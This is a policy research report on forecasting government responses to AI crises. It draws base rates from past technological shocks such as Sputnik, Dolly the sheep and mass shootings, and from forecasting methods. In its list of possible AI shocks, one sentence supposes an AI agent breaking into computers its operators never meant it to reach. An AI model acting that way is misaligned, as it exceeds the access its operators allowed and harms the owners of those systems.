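# Forecasting how governments will respond to AI crises from their responses to past technological shocks

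## What is being forecast, and how past cases can help

Forecasting how governments will respond to an AI crisis means predicting what a given government would do within a week, a month, six months and a year of a shock caused by an AI system. Companies, legislators and safety researchers already plan around such predictions, though few of them write them down. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect a warning shot, an AI incident short of catastrophe that alerts governments to greater danger. Their plans often depend on governments then acting quickly and sensibly, but it is unclear whether they would. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, calls for historical case studies of warning shots and "what leads to effective change", and for a suitable emergency plan for the US government.

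Older technologies provide some evidence, because governments have faced sudden public alarm about new inventions many times and left dated records of their letters, orders, hearings and votes. A researcher can count the days between the alarm and each action, note what kind of action it was, and check whether a court or legislature later undid it.

Four cases come up most often. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and within a year the United States had created a civilian space agency. Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and ten days later President Clinton banned federal funding for human cloning. The early internet produced two scares. A self-copying program disabled thousands of computers in 1988, and a panic over online pornography in 1995 helped to pass a US law whose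 central provisions the Supreme Court struck down in 1997. Cryptocurrency businesses have collapsed repeatedly, among them the exchange FTX in November 2022, and governments have responded to the technology in quite different ways.

Three things about a government's response to an AI crisis are worth forecasting. Speed is the number of days the government takes to act. Form is the type of action: an inquiry, money, a new agency, a ban or a licensing scheme. A response overreaches if a court or legislature later undoes it, if it costs far more than the harm it prevented, or if it aims at the wrong target.

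### Terms, and when the clock starts

In this report, a shock is an event that most people did not expect and that makes a technology's power or danger plain within days. This definition excludes slow harms, even serious ones such as the damage that lead in petrol did to children's health over decades.

The first official act is the first formal step a government takes after a shock, such as an order, an inquiry or a new team. A signed letter commissioning a study counts, but a minister's remark to reporters does not. A binding measure is a rule, order or ban with legal force, whether or not a legislature passed it. A statute is a law that a legislature has passed.

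A government's first official act, a binding measure and a statute can come at very different times, as the US response to Dolly shows. The first official act came on 24 February 1997, when Clinton (1997), in *Letter to National Bioethics Advisory Commission Chair Harold Shapiro*, asked the commission to review the legal and ethical issues. On 4 March, Clinton's *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (1997) bound federal agencies but not privately funded laboratories. *Cloning* (Wright 2003), a chronology from the research service of the US Congress, records that the House of Representatives passed a ban on human cloning in July 2001 but that the bill went no further in the Senate. The United States therefore took two days to respond to Dolly with an official act and ten days with a binding measure, and after more than four years it still had no statute.

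These counts all start on the day the public learns of the event. The Roslin Institute (2024), where scientists cloned Dolly, gives her birth date as 5 July 1996. The institute's *The Life of Dolly* puts the announcement on 22 February 1997, a date the team chose to coincide with its scientific paper. Starting from her birth would raise Clinton's count from two days to 234, and the scientists' publication schedule would account for nearly all of it.

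One drawback of this rule is that the date when the public learned of an event can be slightly uncertain. Wright's chronology dates the Dolly news to 23 February, but Clinton's letter of 24 February refers to news "reported today". An error of a day or two matters in a one-week forecast but not in a one-year forecast. Private warnings are a larger worry. If an AI company told a government about an incident three weeks before telling the public, the government would seem to have responded faster than it did, and the records might never show that it had been warned.

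### Four kinds of shock

Sputnik and Dolly were demonstrations, events that changed what people believed a technology could do. They hurt no one, and the alarm was about what might come next. The 1988 worm was a malfunction. Its author meant it to spread without disrupting the machines it reached, but it overloaded them. The failure of FTX was a financial loss, and its customers could say how much money they were missing. A physical accident injures people or contaminates land, as the explosion of the Chernobyl reactor did in 1986.

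AI could produce any of these. A laboratory might report that a model can do something alarming, such as design a dangerous pathogen, although it has caused no harm yet. An AI agent might break into computers its operators never meant it to access. Automated trading might wipe out savings, and an AI system running a vehicle or a chemical plant might kill people.

Sorting past shocks by kind is useful because the kind of shock probably affects which officials take charge and what powers they already hold. A nuclear regulator usually handles reactor accidents and can order a plant to close. When the cloning of Dolly the sheep was announced, US law did not regulate human cloning, and the president began by asking a commission for advice. This is a reason to expect the speed and form of government responses to vary with the kind of shock, but that expectation has to be checked against the records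 of past cases.

Some cases are hard to classify. The 1995 internet pornography scare had no single victim and no broken machine. It is closest to the demonstrations, because people were alarmed to discover what the internet could carry. Other events belong to two kinds, as when a malfunction causes a financial loss. It makes sense to label these by what alarmed the public in the first days, because that is what officials were responding to.

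### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to the one being forecast. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes an example from *Superforecasting*, a book on prediction by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. In the example, someone describes the Renzetti family in detail and asks whether they own a pet. A good forecaster starts with the share of American households that own a pet, which the book gives as 62%, and then adjusts it for the details about the Renzettis.

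Even in this easy example, the number goes out of date and depends on the exact question. The American Pet Products Association's *U.S. Pet Industry Reaches $158 Billion in 2025* (2026) counts 95 million households with at least one pet. It also equates 71 million dog-owning households with 53% of the total, which implies that about 70% of households have a pet of any kind. The share is 53% for dogs and 39% for cats. "Will the government respond?" is just as loose, so the definitions above need to be precise.

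### Past cases against present details

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which is evidence about the particular case, from distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. Later writers call a forecast based on the details of the case the inside view, and one based on the record of similar cases the outside view.

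*Beware the 'inside view'* describes a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school textbook on decision making in Israel in the 1970s. The members privately estimated that a finished draft would take between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert knew this but had still guessed about two years. The book took eight years. Kahneman calls the closeness of that match a fluke. He favors the outside view for a more general reason, which is that a forecaster can use a well-chosen class of similar cases to find roughly where the answer lies.

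The details mislead because a plan succeeds only if many separate things all go right, and people underrate the chance that at least one goes wrong. If passing a law takes six independent steps, from drafting a bill to the president's signature, and each has an 80% chance of success, the chance of completing all six is about 26%. A commentator's account of how a law would pass after an AI disaster can therefore be convincing at every step and still describe an unlikely outcome. The cloning ban, for example, passed the House but stopped in the Senate.

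Details still carry information, and Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to combine the two sources:

1. Choose a reference class.
2. Find the average outcome in the class, and the spread.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand.
4. Judge how well such intuitions predict outcomes, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly).
5. Move the estimate toward the class average to match.

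In their example, a publisher expects a new book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. The publisher thinks they could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Picking correctly with probability p gives a predictability of 2p − 1, here 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. At a predictability of zero, the forecast would be 4,000 for every book. Similarly, someone with a strong feeling about how a particular president or cabinet would react should first ask how often such feelings have been right.

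Knowing the details of a case also narrows the range of outcomes less than most people expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, if predictability is ρ, the range is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. When ρ is 0.4, it is still 92% as wide.

Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had systematically tested these procedures. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) applied the argument to business decisions, again holding that people treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a team in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, directly tested whether reference classes help with political events. According to Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), most questions concerned events between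 a month and a year away. That range is close to the horizons that matter here, though it doesn't cover the one-week forecast.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned some of the project's volunteers to a training session of under an hour. Training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%, as measured by the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. In the final year, trained forecasters also marked which of the ten taught principles they had used. Using comparison classes, also called reference classes, was most strongly linked to accuracy. The principles about politics, such as knowing who holds power and how institutions usually behave, showed no benefit, which gives some reason to doubt forecasts of a government based mainly on knowledge of its personalities.

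Ticked boxes are weak evidence, however. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), including Tetlock, called the earlier result "far from decisive" and trained a program to detect comparison classes in what forecasters wrote. Forecasters who used them more were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18 in a sample of 485 people and 0.32 across 1,948 forecaster-years in the original tournament. These correlations are modest, accounting for about 3% and 10% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. Some of the correlation may also arise because careful people both use comparison classes and forecast well for other reasons.

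Sources differ on how much the details of a case should count. Econlib's post argues that most people would forecast better if they ignored the news and used base rates alone. Karvetski and colleagues are more cautious, and grant that shrewd insight into an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude reference class that groups unlike cases. The dispute is mostly about the quality of the class, which is much worse for technological shocks than for pets, where it contains millions of households.

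### Few cases, and the wrong ones remembered

There are few usable cases, and widening the class does not fully solve the problem because it brings in cases that are less alike. Kahneman and Tversky illustrated this trade-off with books. The class of all hardcover novels gives a reliable average but mixes very different books, while the class of books by the same author is a closer match but may contain only two or three. The same trade-off applies when choosing between "all technological shocks since 1945" and "American shocks involving software". Nuclear weapons, the comparison AI researchers make most readily, provide only one history to learn from. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that literature, notes that Zaidi and Dafoe raised this "n=1" objection in 2021 and also warned about bias in the historical record.

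One partial remedy is to forecast a quantity that can be compared across cases. Kahneman and Tversky observed that the costs of two development projects may be impossible to compare, while the percentages by which they went over budget are quite easy to compare. Government responses to a satellite launch, a cloned sheep and a bankrupt exchange have little in common as policies, but the number of days until the first official act can be counted for all three. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* treats uniqueness as a matter of degree and advises forecasters to look for comparison classes even for events that seem to have no precedent.

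Small samples also make people overconfident. In the studies Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true answer, but the answer typically fell outside them more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters did far better, probably because they make similar forecasts constantly and soon learn the result, which nobody can do with technological shocks.

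The cases that come to mind are also skewed toward strong responses. Sputnik is famous partly because the United States responded so strongly to it, and people rarely write books about a shock that led to one committee hearing and then nothing. As an invented example, suppose there were twenty shocks and governments acted forcefully after five. If historians remember all five of those and only three of the other fifteen, forceful action appears to follow five shocks out of eight, or 63%, when the true rate is 25%. Studying those eight more closely will not reveal the error. A forecaster has to look for the other twelve, including the accidents and scandals after which governments did very little.

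## How a shock becomes government action

A shock leads to a law only if journalists cover it, officials take it up, and someone proposes a measure that people with power will adopt. A response can stop at any of these steps, though the early ones are easier. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reports that most disasters bring a rise in media and official attention, but that many never lead governments to explore what to do differently.

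### From event to decision

Worse events get more coverage. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) measured the airtime that the three main US television networks gave to gun-related stories on their evening news in the ten days after each mass shooting. Shootings that killed ten or more people got far more airtime than those that killed six to nine, which got more than those that killed four or five.

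Officials' attention also rises, though perhaps by less. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases from 1995 to 2020 in the *New York Times* and in the *Congressional Record*, which prints what members of Congress say on the floor. Excluding COVID-19, about 39,500 more cases in a quarter was associated with about 48% more newspaper stories and 26% more entries in the *Record*.

Agencies, legislative committees, think tanks and official commissions then all investigate at once, according to the introduction to *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), a book on regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. The investigators ask what went wrong, whether better policy would have prevented it, and what to change, if anything.

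Some people can skip most of this search because they have a ready-made proposal, a policy that someone drafted before the shock that made it popular. In May 2020, for example, the urgency of the pandemic led the US House of Representatives to allow remote hearings and a form of proxy voting. A commission had recommended such changes after the attacks of September 2001, and reformers had raised them regularly since.

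How quickly a government acts depends on who can make the decision. Luca and colleagues point out that a president can order disaster relief or a military strike within hours or days, while a state legislature usually has to wait for its next session. Cloning followed this pattern, with Clinton quickly issuing a memorandum while a ban stalled in Congress. A legislature already in session can still act very quickly when it is spending money. Members of Congress introduced an $8.3 billion coronavirus package on 4 March 2020, and it became law two days later.

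Much of the regulatory work after a crisis happens once public interest has faded. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which sudden alarm gives way to boredom as people realize what the solutions would cost. In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, a presentation from the project behind *Policy Shock*, Balleisen (2014) estimated that the regulatory process often takes a decade or more, because it is hard to establish causes and to write and apply new rules. His examples were the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crash, and Basel III, the international standards for banks that followed the same crisis.

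### Four explanations of why only some shocks lead to change

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy* (1984). As DeLeo and colleagues summarize it, three streams of activity run side by side. The problem stream contains the troubles competing for officials' attention, which officials learn about from statistics, feedback on existing programs, and sudden events. The policy stream contains proposed solutions. The politics stream consists of the party balance, interest groups' demands, and the national mood as politicians perceive it. When the streams join, they open a policy window, a short period in which a large change can pass because a problem, a workable proposal, and political will coincide.

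If Kingdon is right, even a terrible event will change little when nobody has a workable proposal, and the form of a response will depend heavily on what people had already drafted. The response might therefore fit the cause of the shock poorly.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist and a coauthor of *During Disaster*, concentrated on the event itself. Here, a focusing event is a sudden, visible, harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem at the same time. Birkland's 1997 definition is stricter in requiring that the event be rare and that the harm fall on a particular place or community. It is looser in including events that reveal a possible future harm, such as the demonstrations of Sputnik and Dolly.

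In Birkland's approach, the features of the event itself matter, and researchers can measure many of them, such as deaths, damage and the size of the area affected. DeLeo and colleagues add that sudden events tend to be more influential, partly because officials can present the harm as bad luck and escape blame. They also point to research on floods, which suggests that a single event rarely opens a policy window and that windows tend to open as experience of similar events accumulates. If so, the third AI incident of a given type might matter more than the first, even if it is no worse.

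Governments may respond to an event even if it fits Birkland's definition poorly. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 was a poor fit because the disease spread over weeks, affected the whole world and was known to officials before most of the public. Congress still passed eleven laws about it in roughly six months. DeLeo and colleagues regard these laws as relief for that emergency, not as lessons that would help prevent the next one.

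Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy in most areas barely changes for years and then changes a great deal in a short time. In the quiet periods, a small circle of specialists in agencies, committees and industry controls policy. When outsiders begin to see the issue differently, other institutions claim authority over it, and the specialists can quickly lose control. The trigger can be a disaster or another event, such as a major court ruling.

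If change comes in bursts, most shocks will lead to almost no government action and a few to very large responses, so the mean response can be far from the typical one. A forecast that gives only a middle value would therefore be misleading. Forecasts need to give some probability to almost no action and some to much more action than anyone is proposing now.

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how public alarm can grow out of proportion to a danger. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argued that this habit combines with two social processes:

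- In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk adopt the beliefs that others appear to hold.
- In a reputational cascade, people repeat or tolerate a view because they want approval, whatever they privately think.

Each new statement about a risk makes it easier to recall, so it seems more plausible and prompts more statements. Kuran and Sunstein called this cycle an availability cascade. A striking event usually starts it, and activists, companies or officials with an agenda, whom they called availability entrepreneurs, try to trigger or steer it. Their examples of cascades that led to costly errors included the alarm over chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State and the scare over Alar, a chemical used on apples.

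This explanation differs from others in implying that the strength of a response depends more on how vividly and how often people talk about a danger than on the size of the harm. The panic behind the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law on online indecency, is an obvious candidate example. The same process might also explain why countries respond differently to the same danger. Sunstein (2005) argued in *Precautions against What?* that availability and cascades help explain why people in different nations fear different risks.

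Kuran and Sunstein granted that cascades are not always harmful, since campaigns can overcome public apathy about a serious and neglected problem. Their remedies for harmful cascades included insulating civil servants more from mass demands, cost-benefit analysis, and a public database of scientific information about risks. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues objected to Sunstein's faith in experts. They argued that regulating a risk also endorses one side's contested cultural values, and that expert cost-benefit analysis ignores this. The objection matters for counting overreach, because whether a response cost "far more than the harm it prevented" depends partly on what one counts as a harm.

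### What mass shootings do to gun laws

The best statistical evidence on shocks and legislation comes from American gun politics. Luca and colleagues searched for every firearm bill in the fifty state legislatures from 1990 to 2014 and found 20,409, of which 3,199 became law. They compared these with 169 mass shootings, defined as incidents in which at least four people died, excluding family killings and crimes linked to gangs or drugs. Such shootings accounted for about 0.13% of US gun deaths, so a legislature that responded only to the number of deaths would hardly react to them.

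The study used a difference-in-differences design. Suppose a state goes from 16 gun bills a year to 20 after a shooting, while the number in states without a shooting goes from 16 to 18. The national trend explains two of the four extra bills, and the other two count as the effect of the shooting. The study's actual model also allowed each state its own usual level and its own trend over time.

This works only if shootings occur more or less at random with respect to gun politics. Of 32 economic, demographic and policy variables, only unemployment was associated with a higher chance of a shooting. Since high unemployment also went with fewer gun bills, it could not have produced the main result. A test using fake shootings, assigned at random to states and years without real ones, found no effect.

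In the year after a mass shooting, the number of gun bills in the state rose by 15%, or about 2.4 more bills in an average state. Each additional death added about 2.3%. The study estimates that roughly 125 people would have to die in ordinary gun homicides to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. It describes that figure as imprecise, and the two groups of victims differ in other ways that might also affect legislators. Still, Kuran and Sunstein's work would lead one to expect this pattern, in which vivid deaths count for much more than common ones.

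The results for laws were very different from the results for bills, and depended on which party controlled the legislature:

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican-controlled legislature | Democratic-controlled legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | up 48% | up 11%, not statistically significant |
| Gun laws enacted | up 32% | up 7%, not statistically significant |
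| Laws loosening restrictions | up 115% | down, not statistically significant |
| Laws tightening restrictions | no significant change | no significant change |

The bills introduced after a shock differ from the laws passed because they need different amounts of support. One legislator can easily introduce a bill, if only to show constituents some concern, but passing a law takes a majority. That majority generally uses the moment to pass what it already wanted. Republican legislators mostly believed that armed citizens deter attackers, and gun-rights supporters were better organized than their opponents. The year after a shooting at Santa Fe High School, for example, Texas expanded a program that trains teachers to carry weapons.

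The figures on the direction of laws are less solid than the figures on bills. Luca and colleagues hired two people to read a summary of each law and mark it as tightening or loosening. The readers agreed only 52% of the time, and only 37% of the laws were usable. The estimates for tightening are also imprecise, so a modest increase is possible. The one exception was that tightening laws rose significantly under both parties after shootings that killed ten or more people, though this rests on only 11 combinations of state and year. An AI disaster that killed many people would be closer to those 11 cases than to the average shooting, but they are too few to support a confident forecast.

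The design also misses any reaction shared by the whole country. If a massacre in one state prompted new bills in all fifty, the model would treat the change as part of the national trend. The true effect of the most famous shootings could therefore be larger than estimated.

Mass shootings do not seem to lead to government action by changing legislators' minds. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2025) uses votes from 2011 to 2022 to score legislators from −1 (most permissive on guns) to 1 (most restrictive), and compares those who had a shooting in their district with those who never did. In California, which had eleven shootings, the average shift was −0.023, with a margin of error from roughly −0.15 to 0.11. Adding five more states brought the totals to 28 shootings and 1,864 legislators, and there was again no change on average.

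California legislators interviewed for the study largely believed that they had responded, for instance by bringing bills they would not otherwise have brought. One Republican said that party leaders had threatened to withdraw support from anyone who spoke about gun control, a claim the researchers could not confirm. Legislators may also have had little room to change their votes, since someone who already votes for every restriction cannot vote for more. The study cannot detect a shift that affects all legislators at once, because the comparison group would shift too.

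Seventeen of the 28 shootings, analyzed individually, were followed by a significant change in legislators' votes, eight toward gun control and nine away from it. Each estimate depends on the votes of one or two legislators, so some may reflect ordinary changes in one person's record. The results give little reason to think anyone could have predicted the direction of the change from the shooting itself.

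The two studies suggest that a shock mainly affects what comes to a vote, while legislators vote according to positions they already held. This supports Kingdon's emphasis on existing proposals and the party balance. How well this finding applies to AI depends on whether the parties have settled positions on the technology when the shock comes. If they do not, legislators' views may be easier to change.

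### When crises change regulation and when they only seem to

Governments don't seem to learn readily from natural disasters, even though these are less partisan than guns. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 10,976 natural hazard events in 85 countries over eight years with changes in each country's policies for reducing disaster risk. Neither the number nor the severity of events, measured by deaths, economic losses and people affected, was generally associated with better policy. Nohrstedt said that a country's level of development and the type of disaster made no difference either (Uppsala University, *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected*, 2021).

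The study averages about 16 events per country per year, however, so many of them must have been floods or storms of the kind a government expects, rather than shocks. It is good evidence that ordinary disasters do not steadily improve policy, but weaker evidence about what happens after a rare and startling one.

The *Policy Shock* project, led by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener of Duke University, produced ten case studies of such events in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance in the United States, Europe and Japan. The editors' concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (2017), warns that some crises lead to no significant regulatory change, while some important rules arrive without a crisis. The US Acid Rain Program of 1990 is one such rule. The editors wanted to know how regulation changes, so they chose cases in which it usually did. Their collection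 therefore cannot provide a base rate for how often governments act after a crisis.

The editors suggest that mass shootings in the United States may be a case of crisis without significant change, and DeLeo and colleagues write that school shootings do not often change policy. But the gun study found that policy in Republican states changed substantially, in the direction that most commentators were not looking for. It is therefore safer to count every rule change after a past shock, including those that give the technology more freedom, and to note the direction of each.

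Even a response in the expected direction can be empty. The publisher's description of *Policy Shock* places responses on a range that runs from "cosmetically masking inaction" to stronger incentives, more transparency, reorganized agencies and tighter standards. Balleisen's earlier presentation listed what separates significant change from cosmetic change:

- how much the government had already invested in reforms that opponents had blocked
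- how severe the harm was, and whether the story had clear victims and villains
- whether people thought that the same thing could happen to them
- how well advocates turned the crisis into a persuasive story
- whether similar crises had happened before

The list dates from 2014, three years before the book, and is better read as hypotheses than as measured effects. Its first item is essentially the ready-made proposal, and its last matches the finding that repeated events open policy windows more often than single ones. Balleisen also tentatively suggested that the response to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 was limited or cosmetic. The spill killed eleven workers and put nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, which suggests that severity alone does not guarantee a substantial response.

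In the companion presentation *Recalibrating Risk*, Wiener (2014) raised the possibility that a given accident may seem more scandalous as a society becomes safer. This would complicate comparisons over time. It would also mean that an AI accident in a generally well-run industry might provoke a stronger reaction than a worse accident in an industry where people expect accidents.

Cosmetic changes are hard to identify from a list of government actions and their dates. A new committee and a new licensing system both count as official acts, and officials may announce either one with a promise that the crisis will never happen again. DeLeo and colleagues note that passing a law is not evidence that a government has learned anything, since many laws just give existing programs more money. Forecasters should therefore state whether they expect a binding measure and, preferably, whether they expect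 anyone to enforce it.

### What a forecaster can observe in advance

Taken as a whole, the idea of a policy window explains events only after they happen. If a law passes, an analyst concludes that a window was open, and if it fails, that the window was closed. Birkland comes close to conceding part of this when he writes of "potential" focusing events, since nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will get. A forecast that "a policy window will open" is nearly useless unless it specifies something that could turn out false.

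Several of the ingredients do exist before the shock, however, and anyone can check them:

1. **Drafted proposals.** A forecaster can read the bills, see who sponsors them and find out how earlier votes went.
2. **Legal powers.** Statutes show whether an agency can already order a product off the market or close a facility, or whether it would need a new law.
3. **The majority and its existing wishes.** In the gun data, party control was known before each shooting and helped to predict the direction of the laws that followed.
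4. **The calendar.** A shock just after a legislature goes home will probably take longer to produce a statute.
5. **Recent similar events.** If officials have already dealt with several incidents of the same kind, the next one may find them readier to act.

A drafted bill alone is weak evidence. Fewer than one in six of the gun bills became law, and a contested subject will always have drafts pointing in opposite directions. A proposal that passed one chamber, or that a committee only just rejected, deserves much more weight. Introduction dates can also mislead. Official records list the CARES Act, the $2 trillion coronavirus relief law, as introduced in January 2019, before anyone had heard of the disease, because Congress reused the number of an unrelated bill.

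Other information arrives only in the first days after the shock, such as the number of victims, who is blamed and how long the story stays in the news. Luca and colleagues found that an extra hour of gun-related coverage after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills, although they could not separate the effect of coverage from that of a higher death toll. A forecaster could make an estimate before any shock, based on existing proposals and powers, and revise it about a week after one. Comparing both versions with what the government did would show whether the details of the event improved the forecast.

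## Sputnik and Dolly: two shocks that hurt no one

Sputnik and Dolly both demonstrated what a new technology could do. The US government responded to Sputnik by spending money and creating agencies to advance American rocketry, but it responded to Dolly by trying to stop anyone from using the new technique on people. Congress passed two major laws within eleven months of Sputnik, but it has never passed a law against human cloning.

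### Sputnik: the first two months

The launch surprised the American public more than it surprised the government. In 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union had both announced plans to launch a satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a research program that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Most Americans assumed that theirs would go first. The Soviet satellite, a 184-pound metal ball that reached orbit on 4 October 1957, was alarming mainly because of the rocket that launched it. The Soviet Union had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August, and a rocket that could lift a satellite might also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

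The United States could probably have launched the first satellite. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* (2024), a chapter in a book on President Eisenhower, describes an Army test rocket that climbed 682 miles in September 1956, high enough to launch a satellite. Its designer, Wernher von Braun, had been ordered not to put one on board. The administration had given the satellite to a separate Navy project, Vanguard, to keep the work scientific and avoid slowing down military missiles.

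Eisenhower first tried to calm people. At a press conference on 9 October 1957, he said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota" (Eisenhower, 1957, *The President's News Conference*). He added that the US satellite budget had grown from $22 million to $110 million and that nobody had ever asked for extra money to go faster. The day before, he had privately asked the outgoing defense secretary to have the Army prepare a rocket as a backup to Vanguard. According to NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air*, the order reached the Army's arsenal in Alabama only on 8 November.

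This makes the first official act hard to date. The government took four days if Eisenhower's private request counts, and 34 if only public, formal steps do. On 7 November Eisenhower spoke to the nation from the Oval Office, created the post of presidential science adviser for James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and announced a single director for all guided missiles. By then the Soviet Union had launched a second, much heavier satellite with a dog on board, so the November measures were a response to two shocks.

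The new arrangements were mostly reorganizations of existing ones. On 21 November, Eisenhower established the President's Science Advisory Committee by moving an existing committee from the Office of Defense Mobilization into the White House. The physicist Isidor Rabi had suggested the adviser's post at a meeting that officials had already scheduled when Sputnik was launched.

### Who was alarmed

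Accounts differ on how much Sputnik frightened Americans. Eilene Galloway, an analyst who helped draft the law that created NASA, recalled half a century later in the article *50 Years Ago* that "everybody became absolutely terrified". The historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most people did not panic and that politicians and journalists generated the crisis, some sincerely and others because Eisenhower looked vulnerable.

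The surveys described in *Sputnik and the Race for Space* fit Mieczkowski's account better. The pollster Claude Robinson found that 95% of Americans knew about Sputnik but 40% had dismissed it without serious thought, and that 80% believed the United States was at least even with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. Robinson added some of the data after the first American satellite went up, which probably made the answers calmer. Eisenhower's approval fell from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November, but the fight over school desegregation in Little Rock and a weak economy were also hurting him.

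If the public was fairly calm, then pressure from a few powerful people was enough to produce a very large response. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat, blamed Eisenhower's budget cuts almost immediately and demanded an investigation. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, began planning one on the night of the launch, according to a former aide. Both were possible presidential candidates in 1960. Johnson's hearings opened on 25 November. NASA's *65 Years Ago* records that they took more than 1,300 pages of testimony from 73 witnesses. During the hearings, on 6 December, the first Vanguard rocket to carry a satellite rose about four feet and exploded in front of the press.

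### Two new agencies

The Defense Department moved first because it didn't need a new law. On 7 February 1958 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy signed a directive creating the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). According to *ARPA Is Born*, a page by the agency, now called DARPA, the agency's first subjects were space technology, missile defense and solid rocket fuel.

ARPA's role in space was brief. Its chief scientist, Herbert York, later wrote that the staff knew it was temporary because the White House and Congress were already planning a civilian agency. Van Atta reports in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* that about half of ARPA's personnel left with the space programs. York thought the loss helped because it left room for other research, including the work on computer networks that led to the internet. No forecast made in 1957 could have included the internet, and an assessment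 of Sputnik's harms and benefits depends heavily on whether it is counted.

The civilian agency took longer, partly because Eisenhower did not want one. In early February 1958 he told Republican leaders in Congress that space should stay with the military and that he did not think there was an enemy on the moon. But Congress threatened to decide without him. Two senators proposed putting the Atomic Energy Commission in charge of space, and two others wanted a new Department of Science and Technology.

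Eisenhower asked his science advisers for a recommendation, and in March they proposed building the new agency around the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which had studied flight for the government since 1915. Eisenhower agreed and sent Congress a proposal on 2 April. Both chambers had bills twelve days later. The House passed its version on 2 June and the Senate on 16 June. Johnson insisted on a council to advise the president on space, and Eisenhower gave in to speed the bill's passage. He signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July, 298 days after Sputnik's launch and 118 days after sending his proposal.

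Congress could move this quickly because most of NASA already existed. The Spokesman-Review's *The Birth of NASA* says that NASA absorbed NACA's 8,000 employees, three major research facilities and annual budget of more than $100 million. The Army and Navy were already building the rockets. Sputnik created a reason to combine these pieces into one agency, and the president could no longer refuse.

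### An education bill with a new title

The National Defense Education Act is an even clearer case of a ready-made proposal passing through a policy window. For about a decade, the Senate had passed bills for federal school funding, and the House had let them die. The obstacles included the business lobby's opposition to federal control, arguments over money for Catholic schools, and amendments against racial segregation that cost the bills Southern votes.

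In an interview for the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible for education, said that shortly after the launch he wrote a memo telling the committee's chairman, Lister Hill, that Sputnik was their opportunity. The staff spent several weeks collecting proposals from scientific societies and had a bill by January. McClure also claimed credit for the bill's title, which he called "God-awful" but hard for anyone to attack.

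McClure was recalling his own success 25 years later, and the administration had a similar idea. Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible for education, remembered deciding before the launch to drop school construction and concentrate on mathematics and science. Eisenhower sent Congress a four-year, $1.6 billion plan, partly to head off bigger ones. The House cut the plan's 10,000 scholarships a year and moved their $120 million into student loans. The Senate accepted the change, and Eisenhower signed the act on 2 September 1958, 333 days after the launch.

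The act shows how loosely a response can fit its trigger. American students' mathematics had little to do with why the Soviet Union launched first. The Navy's project had started late on a new rocket, while the Army had a suitable one ready. As the committee was finishing the act, the senior Republican proposed an unrelated loyalty oath for anyone who received money, and Hill accepted it, expecting to remove it later. Universities protested loudly. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the National Defense Education Act*, Eisenhower (1958) called the act an emergency undertaking that would end after four years. Congress instead extended it several times, and the loan program survived under other names until 2017.

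### The money, and the gap that did not exist

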